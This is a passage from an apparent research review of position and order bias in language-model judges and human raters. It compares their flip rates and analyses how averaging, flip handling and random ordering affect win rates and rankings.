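| Llama 3 8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

Blocking attention between the answers changed Llama's bias from the first answer to the second, which fits the explanation that the mask favours distant text and rotary encoding favours nearby text. But it doubled Qwen's bias towards the first answer, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The intervention is good evidence that attention between answers affects the size of the bias, but not that it pushes every judge towards the first answer.

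Blocking also sharply reduced both judges' average accuracy, to 55% and 52%. A smaller visible gap between the answers makes order matter more, which could explain part of Qwen's increase but not Llama's reversal.

Llama's normal figures also have a problem, because its accuracy in random order was 65.3%, while a random mix of the two orders should give about 73%. However, on the full benchmark, Llama also went from almost no lean to a clear lean towards the second answer.

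The same paper contains evidence against any explanation based on the mask and encodings alone. In the Qwen 1.5 family, the 1.8B model chose the preferred answer 36.3% of the time when it came first and 66.2% when it came second. The 32B model showed almost no difference, and the 110B model favoured the first position, choosing the preferred answer 87.2% of the time when it came first and 75.7% when it came second. This shift loosely fits Wu and colleagues' theory, since larger models usually have more layers, but the 4B model favoured the second position even more than the 1.8B model did. The models also differ in what they learned, so comparing them by size alone doesn't identify the cause.

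*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identified components of the model's internal activity whose values rise or fall steadily along the text, and proposed them as a cause of position bias. The task was to retrieve a value from a list of 50 key-value pairs, so it is unclear how far the result applies to judging.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, whose task is closer to judging. All of them were more accurate when the correct option was in certain positions. Most favoured the first option over the last, but DeBERTa strongly favoured the last. Removing position information from the models' internal representations reduced the bias in many cases but did not eliminate it. That information is therefore a cause of the bias, and the remaining bias suggests that the removal was incomplete or that something else contributes.

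A stronger test would both create and remove the bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) did this for seven other biases, such as a preference for answers with a prestigious source. For each bias, the study found a direction in the judge's internal activity. Shifting the activity one way along that direction reproduced the biased scores on clean answers, and shifting it the other way restored the original scores. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. But the judges scored one answer at a time, so the results don't cover order effects.

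### Label habits and training data

A judge can also be biased toward a label. It gives its verdict as a token such as "A" or "B", and some tokens may be more likely than others whatever the prompt contains. Like position bias, this label bias adds a constant to the log-odds of the verdict. If "A" starts with odds of 3 to 2, the judge would choose "A" 60% of the time when the two answers are equally good. If the first answer is always labeled A, label bias can't be distinguished from primacy.

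Victor Wang and colleagues found such a habit in numerical scores. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each and the numbers next to them 0.002. Real differences in quality can't explain this gap. The renaming experiments show that labels can also influence pairwise verdicts, but they don't show whether the influence comes from reading the label or producing it. Asking the judge to quote the opening words of the better answer, instead of giving its label, would help distinguish these two causes.

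Training data could teach a model to favour either a particular label or a particular position. If the better of two texts usually comes first in the comparisons a model learns from, favouring the first text would improve its predictions. Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the left-to-right design of these models, but left the question open.

The effect of worked examples gives some support to the idea that training data causes the bias. Three examples in the prompt removed GPT-3.5's strong lean towards the first answer without changing the network, so the network's design doesn't make that lean inevitable. But learning from a prompt is different from learning in training, and the role of training data in judges' position bias is still conjecture. An experiment could train the same model twice on the same comparisons, once with the better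 answer usually first and once with the order randomized, and then compare how often each version changes its verdict when the answers are swapped.

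## Are human raters less swayed by order than model judges?

Order clearly affected people in the wine tasting and the survey of children's qualities, so the human verdicts that researchers usually use to check model judges may have position bias too. Few studies have measured the effect of order on people comparing answers or essays. Those studies suggest that people lean slightly toward one position on average, but they give much less information about how often a person's verdict would flip if the order were reversed.

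### The same test for people and models

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison of humans and models. In its benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models compared pairs of answers to 50 questions in both orders and picked the more coherent one, with no ties allowed.

The human part of the study used 15 random pairs of answers for each of 25 questions, or 375 different pairs. Three workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged each question, for a total of 75 workers. Each worker judged all 15 pairs for one question in both orders, which produced 2,250 verdicts.

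Koo and colleagues counted how often a judge picked whichever answer came first in both orders, and how often it picked whichever came second in both. For people, they published only the larger figure, 20%. The smaller one could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so the human flip rate is between 20% and 40%.

| Judge | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
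| People | the larger of the two is 20% | | 20–40% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 6% | 23% |
| InstructGPT | 14% | 24% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 3% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 4% | 46% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32% | 17% | 49% |
| Baize 7B | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Random choice | 24% | 25% | 49% |

On the measure published for people, 15 of the 16 models did worse than people, and only GPT-4 did better. Koo and colleagues conclude that most models are more biased than people. Their conclusion is fair for the models they tested, although four of those models gave a usable verdict in at most 36% of cases. But the paper compares the human figures with Vicuna's, and Vicuna flipped as often as a judge choosing at random. The comparison with GPT-4 is much less clear, because people may have flipped slightly less often than GPT-4 or nearly twice as often.

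The human figure of 20% also includes noise. A worker who clicked at random would pick the first answer both times in 25% of pairs, so the 20% could arise without any preference for position. The workers earned $2.50 for 30 comparisons, or about 8 cents per comparison, and some may have read quickly. Repeating some pairs in the same order would have shown how much of the inconsistency came from carelessness.

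Fifteen pairs are too few to measure one worker's bias. A worker with a true rate of 20% would show a rate between 7% and 40% about 95% of the time. The average over 75 workers is far more precise, but the small samples could still inflate it. If Koo and colleagues picked the larger figure separately for each worker, chance alone would raise the average. For example, workers who flipped on 15% of pairs in each direction, and so had no lean, would have an average measured bias of about 20%.

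The test differed slightly between people and models because each worker saw both orders of a pair within one task. A worker who recognised the pair could repeat the earlier verdict, which would lower the human flip rate but not the models'.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a second test of both people and a model, compared 30 models' answers in ten Indian languages. It repeated 10% of the comparisons (1,970 pairs) with the answers swapped. Human and GPT-4-32K verdicts were each over 90% consistent on average, and the paper concludes that both have very low position bias.

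Each human verdict was the majority of three votes, while each model verdict was a single vote. This favors the humans in the comparison, because a majority hides individual inconsistency. Suppose order has no effect and each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time. One rater's verdicts on two showings of the same pair would then differ 18% of the time, but the majority verdicts of two panels of three would differ only about 5% of the time.

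Both people and GPT-4 could also declare a tie, and people did so more often. When human annotators had found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. Ties on close pairs may therefore have raised people's consistency more than GPT-4's.

The pairs were probably easy as well, because Watts and colleagues compared every model with every other in each language, including small models that performed poorly in Indian languages. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of similar answers from one model, it was consistent on only 65% of them. We can therefore learn little from a consistency of 90% about how either people or GPT-4 would handle close pairs.

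### Small leans in large collections

Larger collections of human verdicts show how often raters picked the first answer, but not how often their verdicts flipped when the order was reversed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Zhilin Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most informative, a dataset of paired model answers built for training reward models. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair. They had to say which answer was better and by how much, unless neither was valid. The researchers then averaged the three most similar judgments.

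The second answer won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, while the rest had no overall winner. With roughly 9,000 pairs, this 5.1-point gap is not plausibly due to chance.

Zhilin Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Annotators may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often. The data can't separate these explanations, because each answer had a fixed position and either explanation should lead the second answer to win more often.

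The separate helpfulness ratings also leave it unclear whether the second answers were better. Annotators rated each answer before comparing the two, and they gave the second answer the higher score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. This difference could reflect better answers, but the same annotators rated both answers in the same task, so order could also have affected the ratings.

The sizes of the preferences don't help much in telling an order effect from a difference in quality. Annotators judged the second answer "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, and this 3.7-point difference accounts for nearly three quarters of the second answer's overall lead. Either a weak preference for the last answer or a small difference in quality would mainly change the verdict in close pairs.

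Showing half the annotators the answers in reverse order, or comparing pairs in which the same two models appear in opposite positions, would separate the effect of order from that of quality. For example, if model M beats model N by 10 points when M is second and by 2 points when M is first, quality accounts for a 6-point lead and order shifts it by 4 points in either direction.

Zhilin Wang and colleagues call the human gap relatively small and contrast it with position biases of 25% to 75% for model judges. That range matches Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and Claude-v1, measured as the share of verdicts that flipped towards the first answer minus the share that flipped towards the second. If the order in the human data was effectively random, the human and model figures can be roughly compared. But the models in that test were judging near-equal answers. On Shi and colleagues'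 more varied MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4's corresponding gap was about 2 points, smaller than the human annotators' 5.1.

No More Marking, an organisation that runs comparative assessments of writing for schools, has a far larger collection. Its human judges see two scripts side by side and choose the better one. They chose the left script in 19,003,267 of 37,264,475 decisions, or 51.0%. With this many decisions, even so small a lean is far beyond chance, provided that better scripts didn't appear on the left more often.

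No More Marking also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 398 pairs drawn from 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Teachers had already judged every pair, and their combined verdicts were highly reliable. The model ran at temperature 0 and had to list each story's technical features, with quotations, before choosing. When the organisation swapped the order of the stories, 23% of the model's verdicts changed, and it tended to favour the second story.

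No More Marking concludes that people don't have a similar degree of bias. But the model's 23% is a flip rate, the share of pairs in which swapping the scripts changes the verdict, while the 51% for people is how often they chose the script on the left. A 51% share requires a flip rate of at least 2%, but the rate could be much higher. If people chose whichever script was on the left in 12.5% of pairs, whichever was on the right in 10.5%, and the same script in either order in the rest, they would choose the left script 51% of the time and their flip rate would also be 23%. The teachers' verdicts show that experienced people could agree on the ranking of these stories, but not how often a swap would have changed their minds.

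*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports some further evidence of a left-side lean, among people who label results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. These workers had passed a qualifying test, faced regular audits and earned an hourly wage, so they had little incentive to rush.

We can compare the human leans with those of three recent models. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) removed questions with a single correct answer and had the models judge 27,734 pairs from collections of human preferences, with the answers in each pair shown in random order. In the table, a HelpSteer2 pair without a winner counts as half a pick for each side.

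| Judges | Picked the first or left text | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, No More Marking | 51.0% | 1.0 points towards the left |
| People, HelpSteer2-Preference | 47.5% | 2.5 points towards the second, including any difference in quality |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.9% | 2.1 points towards the second |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 3.1 points towards the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 11.2 points towards the second |

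The human leans are about as large as those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, and much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. People and models judged different pairs, so the table isn't enough to rank people against the two less biased models. But since those models also lean by only a few points, a human lean of that size doesn't prove that people are less biased than every model.

Wedgwood and colleagues also report that people preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, but the researchers assigned the order at random after people had voted. The result would have been about 50% even if every voter had picked the answer on the left, so it is not evidence that people are unbiased.

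### Why human flip rates are rarely known

Because people may remember a pair they have already judged, studies usually show each order to different people, which gives only the net lean.

Suppose 60% of one group choose answer X when it comes first, and 60% of another group choose X when it comes second. The groups show no net lean toward either position. Perhaps 60% of people prefer X in either order, and nobody would change their choice if the order were reversed. The result would be the same if 40% always chose the first answer, 40% always chose the second, and 20% chose X regardless of order, but then 80% would change their choice.

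Waiting before showing raters the reversed pair would weaken their memory of the first showing, but their standards can change in the meantime. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Each month, the same voters became 1.9 percentage points more likely to call both answers bad. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A delayed repeat should therefore work better if raters have to choose a winner.

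Opposite order biases can also cancel out across different kinds of pairs. Dery (2022), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, analysed how 244 students judged projects their classmates presented in class. The students graded each project on a five-point scale, and an app asked them to choose between projects they had given the same grade. Even a weak order effect should matter in such close comparisons.

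Dery measured how often students ranked the tied projects exactly in the order of presentation, which would suggest primacy, or exactly in reverse, which would suggest recency. Neither rate differed significantly from that of random shuffles (p = 0.39 for primacy and 0.91 for recency). The results for individual grades are less uniform.

| Grade | Ranked in order of presentation | Ranked in reverse order |
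| --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding | 19% | 16% |
| Very good | 17% | 10% |
| Good | 19% | 30% |
| Fair | 32% | 42% |
| Needs improvement | 14% | 43% |

Without an order effect, the two percentages in each row should be about equal. But students leaned towards earlier projects in the top two grades and later projects in the other three. The models that Yin and colleagues tested on résumés and colours showed a similar reversal between strong and weak options. This may be a coincidence, since the students seldom gave low grades. But a test that combines all the grades could easily miss opposite leanings, so Dery's result is weak evidence that order had no effect. The projects were also live presentations, not texts that the students could reread.

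### The left answer or the one read first

The 51% in No More Marking's data could reflect a slight preference for the left script or a stronger one for the script read first, since people can start reading on either side of a screen. For example, if 60% of judges start on the left and judges choose the script they read first 55% of the time, the left script would be chosen in 51% of comparisons.

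CoBBLEr gave its workers less freedom to choose their reading order, with on-screen instructions to open System A's answer first and then System B's. The experiment therefore comes closer to measuring the effect of reading order, but a preference for the letter A would produce the same result.

Researchers could separate the effect of side from that of reading order by revealing one answer before the other and varying which side the first one appears on. If people chose the left answer 56% of the time when it appeared first and 46% when it appeared second, the average would be 51%, a 1-point lean towards the left. Half the difference between the two figures would give a 5-point lean towards the answer read first. In ordinary use, recording eye movements or clicks would help show which answer people read first, though people who choose to start on the right may differ in other ways.

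### Do human errors cancel out?

Asking several people can reduce order effects because their biases can cancel out, which doesn't happen when one model is asked several times. If half of a large group choose the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, the group's choices split about evenly even though each person is biased.

Repeated runs of one model share the same bias, so a majority vote over them reduces random variation but strengthens the bias. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers in 73% of single runs will pick it in about 82% of majority votes over three runs. With more runs in the same order, the majority becomes almost certain to choose the first answer.

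Majority voting also amplifies any order bias that human raters share. If every rater independently chose the first of two equal answers 55% of the time, a majority of three would choose it 57% of the time and a majority of 101 about 84% of the time. A larger panel reduces the bias only to the extent that its members favor different positions.

The small leans in the large collections suggest that people share little bias on average across all pairs, but they don't show whether individual raters have large biases that cancel out or hardly any bias. Raters could also share a larger lean on certain pairs, such as those with two strong answers, and a panel would not cancel out the resulting errors.

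Researchers can measure how much raters differ in favouring the first answer without showing anyone the same pair twice. If each rater judges 400 different pairs, with the answers in random order and no ties, the percentage of the time each rater picks the first answer will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across raters. A wider spread would mean that some raters lean more towards the first answer than others.

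The public records of Chatbot Arena may be suitable for testing whether human voters favor the answer on one side. The version that Chen and colleagues used contains about 1.8 million votes, labels the left answer "A" and the right answer "B", and includes an identifier for each voter. Published figures on how often these voters chose each side are hard to find, but researchers could calculate them from the records, along with how much frequent voters differ from one another. They would need to check that the platform assigned the sides at random, and to leave out ties and "both are bad" votes. The identifiers come from network addresses, so several people in one office or household could count as a single voter, which would make individual differences look smaller than they are.

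## What does judging in both orders and averaging fix, and what does it leave?

When two systems' answers are always shown in the same order, that order can decide which system looks better. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Peiyi Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had two models score Vicuna-13B's answers against ChatGPT's, then a version of GPT-3.5, and against those of Alpaca-13B, another small open model. The models judged answers to 80 questions in both orders, with a prompt that told them not to let the order affect their judgment. The table shows how often Vicuna won.

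| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna first | Vicuna second | Average | Verdict changed with the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 42.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 66 when they came second. Someone who tested only the second order would report a clear win for Vicuna.

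The two judges favoured opposite positions, so they disagreed about Vicuna and ChatGPT by 49 points in one order and by 59 points in the opposite direction when the order was swapped. Their averages differ by 5 points. Averaging removed most of the disagreement that came from position, but that doesn't prove either average is right. On Vicuna and Alpaca, the averages still differ by 29 points. ChatGPT may be a worse judge of the difference between those answers, but averaging also pulls a biased judge's win rate towards 50%, as shown below.

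A judge's reputation for favouring one position doesn't show which fixed order is safe either. ChatGPT favoured the second answer here, but GPT-3.5 favoured the first in Zheng and colleagues' test.

Some researchers still use a fixed order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges' verdicts vary, placed a reference answer first and the candidate second in every comparison of its second stage. The paper notes that a position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates. If the preference affects every candidate equally, their ranking should stay the same, but their win rates against the reference would still be wrong.

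Training with a fixed order can reward a model for where its answers appear. Suppose a model learns from a judge that compares its answers with a reference, and its answers are always in the favoured position. If that position adds 2 to the log-odds of winning, an answer exactly as good as the reference wins 88% of the time, and improving the answer enough to add another 1 raises that to 95%. Without the position bias, the same improvement would raise the win rate from 50% to 73%. The model scores well before it has learned anything, and later improvements add little to its reward.

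### Ways to combine the two verdicts

Researchers who judge a pair in both orders can combine the two results in several ways:

- **Average.** Each answer gets the mean of its two scores, and the higher mean wins. If the judge gives verdicts instead of scores, each verdict counts as half a win.
- **Call a flip a tie.** An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times. Zheng and colleagues used this rule and describe it as conservative.
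- **Drop the flipped pairs.** Only pairs with the same winner in both orders count.
- **Send the flipped pairs on.** A person or a stronger judge decides them.

Suppose X wins in both orders in 40 of 100 pairs and Y does in 20. In 30 of the other 40, the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in the remaining 10 it picks whichever comes second.

| Procedure | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's share, a tie as half |
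| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X always first | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| X always second | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Each verdict as half a win | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Flips as ties | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| Flipped pairs dropped | 40 | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| A person decides the flips and picks X in 25 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |

Averaging the verdicts gives X the same overall share as counting flips as ties. Dropping the flips makes X's lead look larger because it excludes the pairs on which the judge had no stable preference. All of these procedures also cancel a preference for the label "A" if the first answer is always labeled "A", because each answer then has that label once.

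Averaging the scores from both orders can produce a winner even when the verdict changes with the order. If the judge gives X 9 and Y 7 when X is shown first, then X 7 and Y 8 when Y is shown first, X wins with an average of 8 to Y's 7.5. Averaging works less well near the top of the scale. Suppose being shown first adds 2 points on a ten-point scale, and X deserves 10 and Y deserves 8. X still scores 10 when shown first, but Y rises to 10 when shown first, so the average gap is 1 point instead of 2.

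More runs in each order reduce noise. In *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), a study of social bias in language models, the judge compares each pair four times, twice in each order, and the majority verdict decides the winner. If a judge always picks X when X comes first and picks X half the time when X comes second, X wins half the time with two verdicts and three quarters of the time with four, and ties otherwise.

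Peiyi Wang and colleagues combined averaging with human help. They collected three sets of scores in each order and measured how mixed the six resulting verdicts were by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of verdicts with a given outcome (win, tie or loss). Six identical verdicts have an entropy of 0, three wins and three losses have 0.69, and two of each outcome have 1.10, the maximum. People then judged the 16 pairs with the highest entropy out of the 80. Agreement with human labels rose from 62.5% to 73.8% for GPT-4 and from 58.7% to 71.3% for ChatGPT.

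Much of this gain comes from how accuracy was measured. The people's majority verdict on the 16 rechecked pairs was also the standard for accuracy, so all 16 apparently counted as correct. GPT-4's total rose by 9 pairs, so it had been right on only 7 of those 16 and on 43 of the other 64. The pairs selected by entropy were harder, but about a third of the verdicts that nobody rechecked were still wrong.

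People may not reliably settle pairs whose verdict flips with the order, either. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that on complex tasks, human verdicts differed between the two orders for 33% of pairs.

The referee can also be another model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, an inexpensive model that returns a probability for each verdict instead of text. They ran it in both orders and passed the pairs with uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra.

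### How averaging weakens the signal

In the log-odds model, the better answer's log-odds of winning are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, where d is the quality difference the judge sees and b is the push from position. Averaging the two chances gives:

average win rate = ½ × [L(d + b) + L(d − b)], where L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the answers are equally good, the average is exactly 50% however large the push, so averaging removes the lean. If the judge thinks one answer is better, that answer's average stays above 50%, but a larger push brings it closer to 50%. The table uses a quality difference of 1.

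| Push | Wins when first | Wins when second | Average | Pairs with the same winner twice | Better answer's share of those pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 29% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 5% | 88% |

With a push of 4, a clear difference in quality looks almost like a draw. Detecting the better answer's lead with 80% power would take about 15 pairs with no push, 40 with a push of 2 and 245 with a push of 4.

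The last column shows what happens when a study drops the flipped pairs. The odds that the better answer wins both times rather than losing both times are:

e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

Dropping the pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped cancels the position bias completely, but it doubles the quality difference in log-odds, so the better answer wins 88% of the remaining pairs instead of the 73% it would win without position bias. The difference doubles however strong the bias is, so halving the log-odds of the 88% would recover the 73%. Averaging the two orders understates the difference by an amount that depends on the bias. The halving correction works only if the runs are independent and all pairs have the same quality difference and bias, and a strong bias leaves very few pairs to count.

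Averaging can also distort a ranking of many systems. Such rankings often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score and treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds of winning. These differences must add up, so if A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, A must score 2 above C. With a position push of 2, however, averaging turns a true difference of 1 into 0.45 and a true difference of 2 into 1.05, which is more than the 0.90 that two differences of 0.45 add up to. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a judge has a position push, generally no single set of scores can reproduce its averaged probabilities.

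Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage:

½ × [(d + b) + (d − b)] = d

If position pushes the log-odds by 2 toward the first answer, the better answer wins 95.3% of the time when it is first and 26.9% when it is second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 3 and −1. Averaging the log-odds gives 1, which corresponds to the correct win rate of 73%.

This method needs good estimates of the judge's probabilities. A single verdict, or ten identical ones, gives an estimate of 0% or 100%, neither of which has finite log-odds. Small errors near 0% and 100% also matter. With a push of 4, recording a 99.3% chance as 99.9% would raise the estimated quality difference from 1 to 1.95.

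The push must also be the same for both answers. Let b₁ be the advantage X gets from coming first, and b₂ the advantage Y gets from coming first. X's log-odds of winning are then d + b₁ in one order and d − b₂ in the other, and the average is:

d + (b₁ − b₂) / 2

Averaging leaves an error equal to half the difference between the two answers' gains from going first. If X is better by 1 but gains only 1 from going first, while Y gains 4, X's average lead is −0.5, so the worse answer wins. This could happen if, for example, a long first answer makes the judge give less weight to the text after it, while a short one doesn't. The problem can't be detected from the results in the two orders, because a different quality gap with equal gains would produce the same results.

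Averaging over both orders cancels a position bias that depends on the pair's overall quality, such as the preference for the first of two good résumés. Overall quality is the same in both orders, so each answer gains or loses the same amount from coming first.

### When order affects some comparisons more than others

Shrinkage matters most when it differs between the results being compared. For example, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models each chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Each model also wrote descriptions. The models judged every pair in both orders, and 27 of the runs recorded how often they chose the first text.

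Order decided 8% to 84% of the pairs in those 27 runs, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 picked the second text about nine times in ten when judging GPT-4's film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92% of the time when judging Mixtral's product descriptions.

When a judge picks the same position twice, each text gets one win. The average over both orders therefore follows a simple rule, where f is the flip rate:

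overall share − 50% = (1 − f) × (share among stable pairs − 50%)

If the model's text wins 90% of the stable pairs, its overall share is 87% when order decides 8% of all pairs, 74% when order decides the median proportion, and 56% when order decides 84%. Removing the flipped pairs changed a run's share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by at most 42.4.

Such shifts can look like a preference. Llama's product descriptions beat the human ones 63% of the time when Llama was the judge and about 82% of the time when the other models judged. This gap seems to come from order effects rather than a weaker preference by Llama for its own writing, since order decided 72% of the pairs when Llama judged and only 26% on average when the others did. By the rule above, Llama's descriptions won about 96% of the stable pairs when Llama judged and about 94% when the others did.

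Żatuchin writes that presentation order lowered the result for Llama's own text from 83% to 63%. The 83% appears to be the other judges' average, because Llama's share among stable pairs must have been much higher.

Mixtral 8x22B shows the opposite pattern. When it judged its own product descriptions, it seemed to favour them by 12 points more than the other judges did, but among stable pairs the difference was only 0.2 points.

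Someone who compared only the balanced win rates would conclude that Llama underrates its own answers and Mixtral overrates its own, although both differences come almost entirely from order. These are older models, and the shares among stable pairs aren't the true preferences either, because those pairs are a selected group. The example is still a good reason to publish the flip rate next to every averaged win rate, since win rates can't be compared directly when their flip rates differ greatly.

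### Both orders or one random order?

Judging in both orders doubles the number of requests per pair. Zheng and colleagues mention randomizing the order as a more aggressive alternative that can work at a large scale. Whether randomizing is better depends on what the verdicts are for.

Suppose a researcher can make N requests and wants to estimate how often system X beats system Y. The systems are evenly matched, there are no ties, and more questions are always available. A win for X counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

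- **Random order on N questions.** Each verdict is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4. The variance of the average is 1/(4N).
- **Both orders on N/2 questions.** A flipped pair always scores 1/2, exactly the true average, so it adds no variance. A stable pair scores 0 or 1. With a flip rate of f, the variance per pair is (1 − f)/4, and the variance of the average is (1 − f)/(2N).

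Random order is more precise when 1/4 < (1 − f)/2, that is, when fewer than half the pairs flip. If a pair is stable, the second verdict repeats the first, so the researcher would learn more from judging a new question.

With 2,000 requests and a flip rate of 20%, judging each pair once in a random order gives a standard error of 1.1 points, and judging each pair in both orders gives 1.4 points. Judging in both orders would need 3,200 requests to be equally precise. With 2,000 requests and a flip rate of 60%, judging in both orders is slightly more precise than random order, with a standard error of 1.0 points.

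The threshold falls if one system is stronger. For an average win rate of w, judging in both orders is more precise when the flip rate exceeds 2w(1 − w), which is 32% if one system wins 80% of the time. The threshold also falls if new questions are expensive. If producing a pair of answers costs as much as g judge requests, the threshold for evenly matched systems is 1/(g + 2), so it drops from 50% when answers are free to 25% when they cost as much as two requests. If no more questions are available, as with the 80 in MT-Bench, the extra requests can't go to new pairs, so judging in both orders is the better use of them.

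When ties are allowed and the systems are evenly matched, judging in both orders is more precise than using a random order if complete reversals outnumber pairs in which the same answer wins twice. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges changed their verdicts after a swap in 34% of cases on average in one condition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47%. These figures include changes to or from a tie, so the rates of complete reversal can't be higher. Random order would probably be better for estimating average win rates there, unless most of the stable verdicts were ties. It would be worse for ChatGPT's comparisons of its own answers with Vicuna's, where 82.5% of verdicts changed.

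*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) reports a text-ranking test that fits this result. The test compared judging pairs in both orders with judging them in only one, using the same number of comparisons and a statistical correction for position bias. Judging in one order often did better when there were few comparisons, and the two methods performed similarly when there were many.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied a related problem, the order of the score options in a grading scale. With ten judgments per item, perfectly balanced orders beat a fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons but were not detectably different from random orders in 10 of 12. Exact balance added little because ten random orders already cancel most of the bias.

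Randomizing the order makes verdicts fair only on average. With a quality difference of 1 and a push of 2, the better answer has a 95% or a 27% chance of winning, depending on which position it is randomly given. If the verdict decides one student's grade or the winner of a contest, the person harmed by the bias isn't helped by someone else having benefited from it.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on 80 pairs, using six judgments per pair for each method. GPT-4 matched the human labels on 62.5% of pairs with three judgments in each order and 60.9% with all six in one random order. ChatGPT's figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. Both models did better with both orders, as expected, since repeating one order keeps its bias, but the differences amount to only one to three pairs.

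Training labels are also individual verdicts. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs once each, in random order, and would reverse its verdict on 400 of them if the order were swapped. If one answer in each pair is better, the random order makes about 200 of those 400 labels wrong, even if the other 600 are all right. Judging in both orders identifies the 400 pairs, so a developer can drop them or label them as ties.

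The problem is likely to be worse in training than on ordinary benchmarks, because training often involves comparing several answers from the same model. Feng and colleagues built a set of such comparisons and found about three times as much inconsistency as with answers from models of differing ability. Three smaller judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of a sample of 1,120 pairs.

Random order has one advantage even here, because the same budget would cover 2,000 pairs instead of 1,000. Deciding between more labels and cleaner ones would require training the same model on each set and comparing the results.

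### Errors that stay when the answers swap places

Combining the two orders can correct only the verdicts that flip when the order is swapped. If one of the two answers is correct, a judge that sees one random order already gets half of those verdicts right on average, so resolving the flips can raise accuracy by at most half the flip rate.

JEV reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 95 of the 1,850 preference pairs that Li and colleagues tested, or 5.1%, so resolving these reversals could add at most 2.6 points of accuracy. JEV was 7 to 28 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, and order can explain only a small part of such a gap.

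A judge can make the same mistake in both orders. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 trials. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of them. Each question appeared only twice, so GPT-4 must have failed in both orders on at least four questions. Counting only consistent verdicts would not have removed those failures.

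Averaging over both orders also leaves preferences for length or style in place, because they depend on the text rather than its position. If a judge gives X an unearned advantage of e for its style, X's log-odds of winning are d + e + b when it comes first and d + e − b when it comes second. Averaging the two removes b and leaves d + e. An answer that is worse by 1 in log-odds but gains 2 from its style still wins 73% of the time after a perfect correction for position.

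Zheng and colleagues demonstrated a preference for longer answers using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

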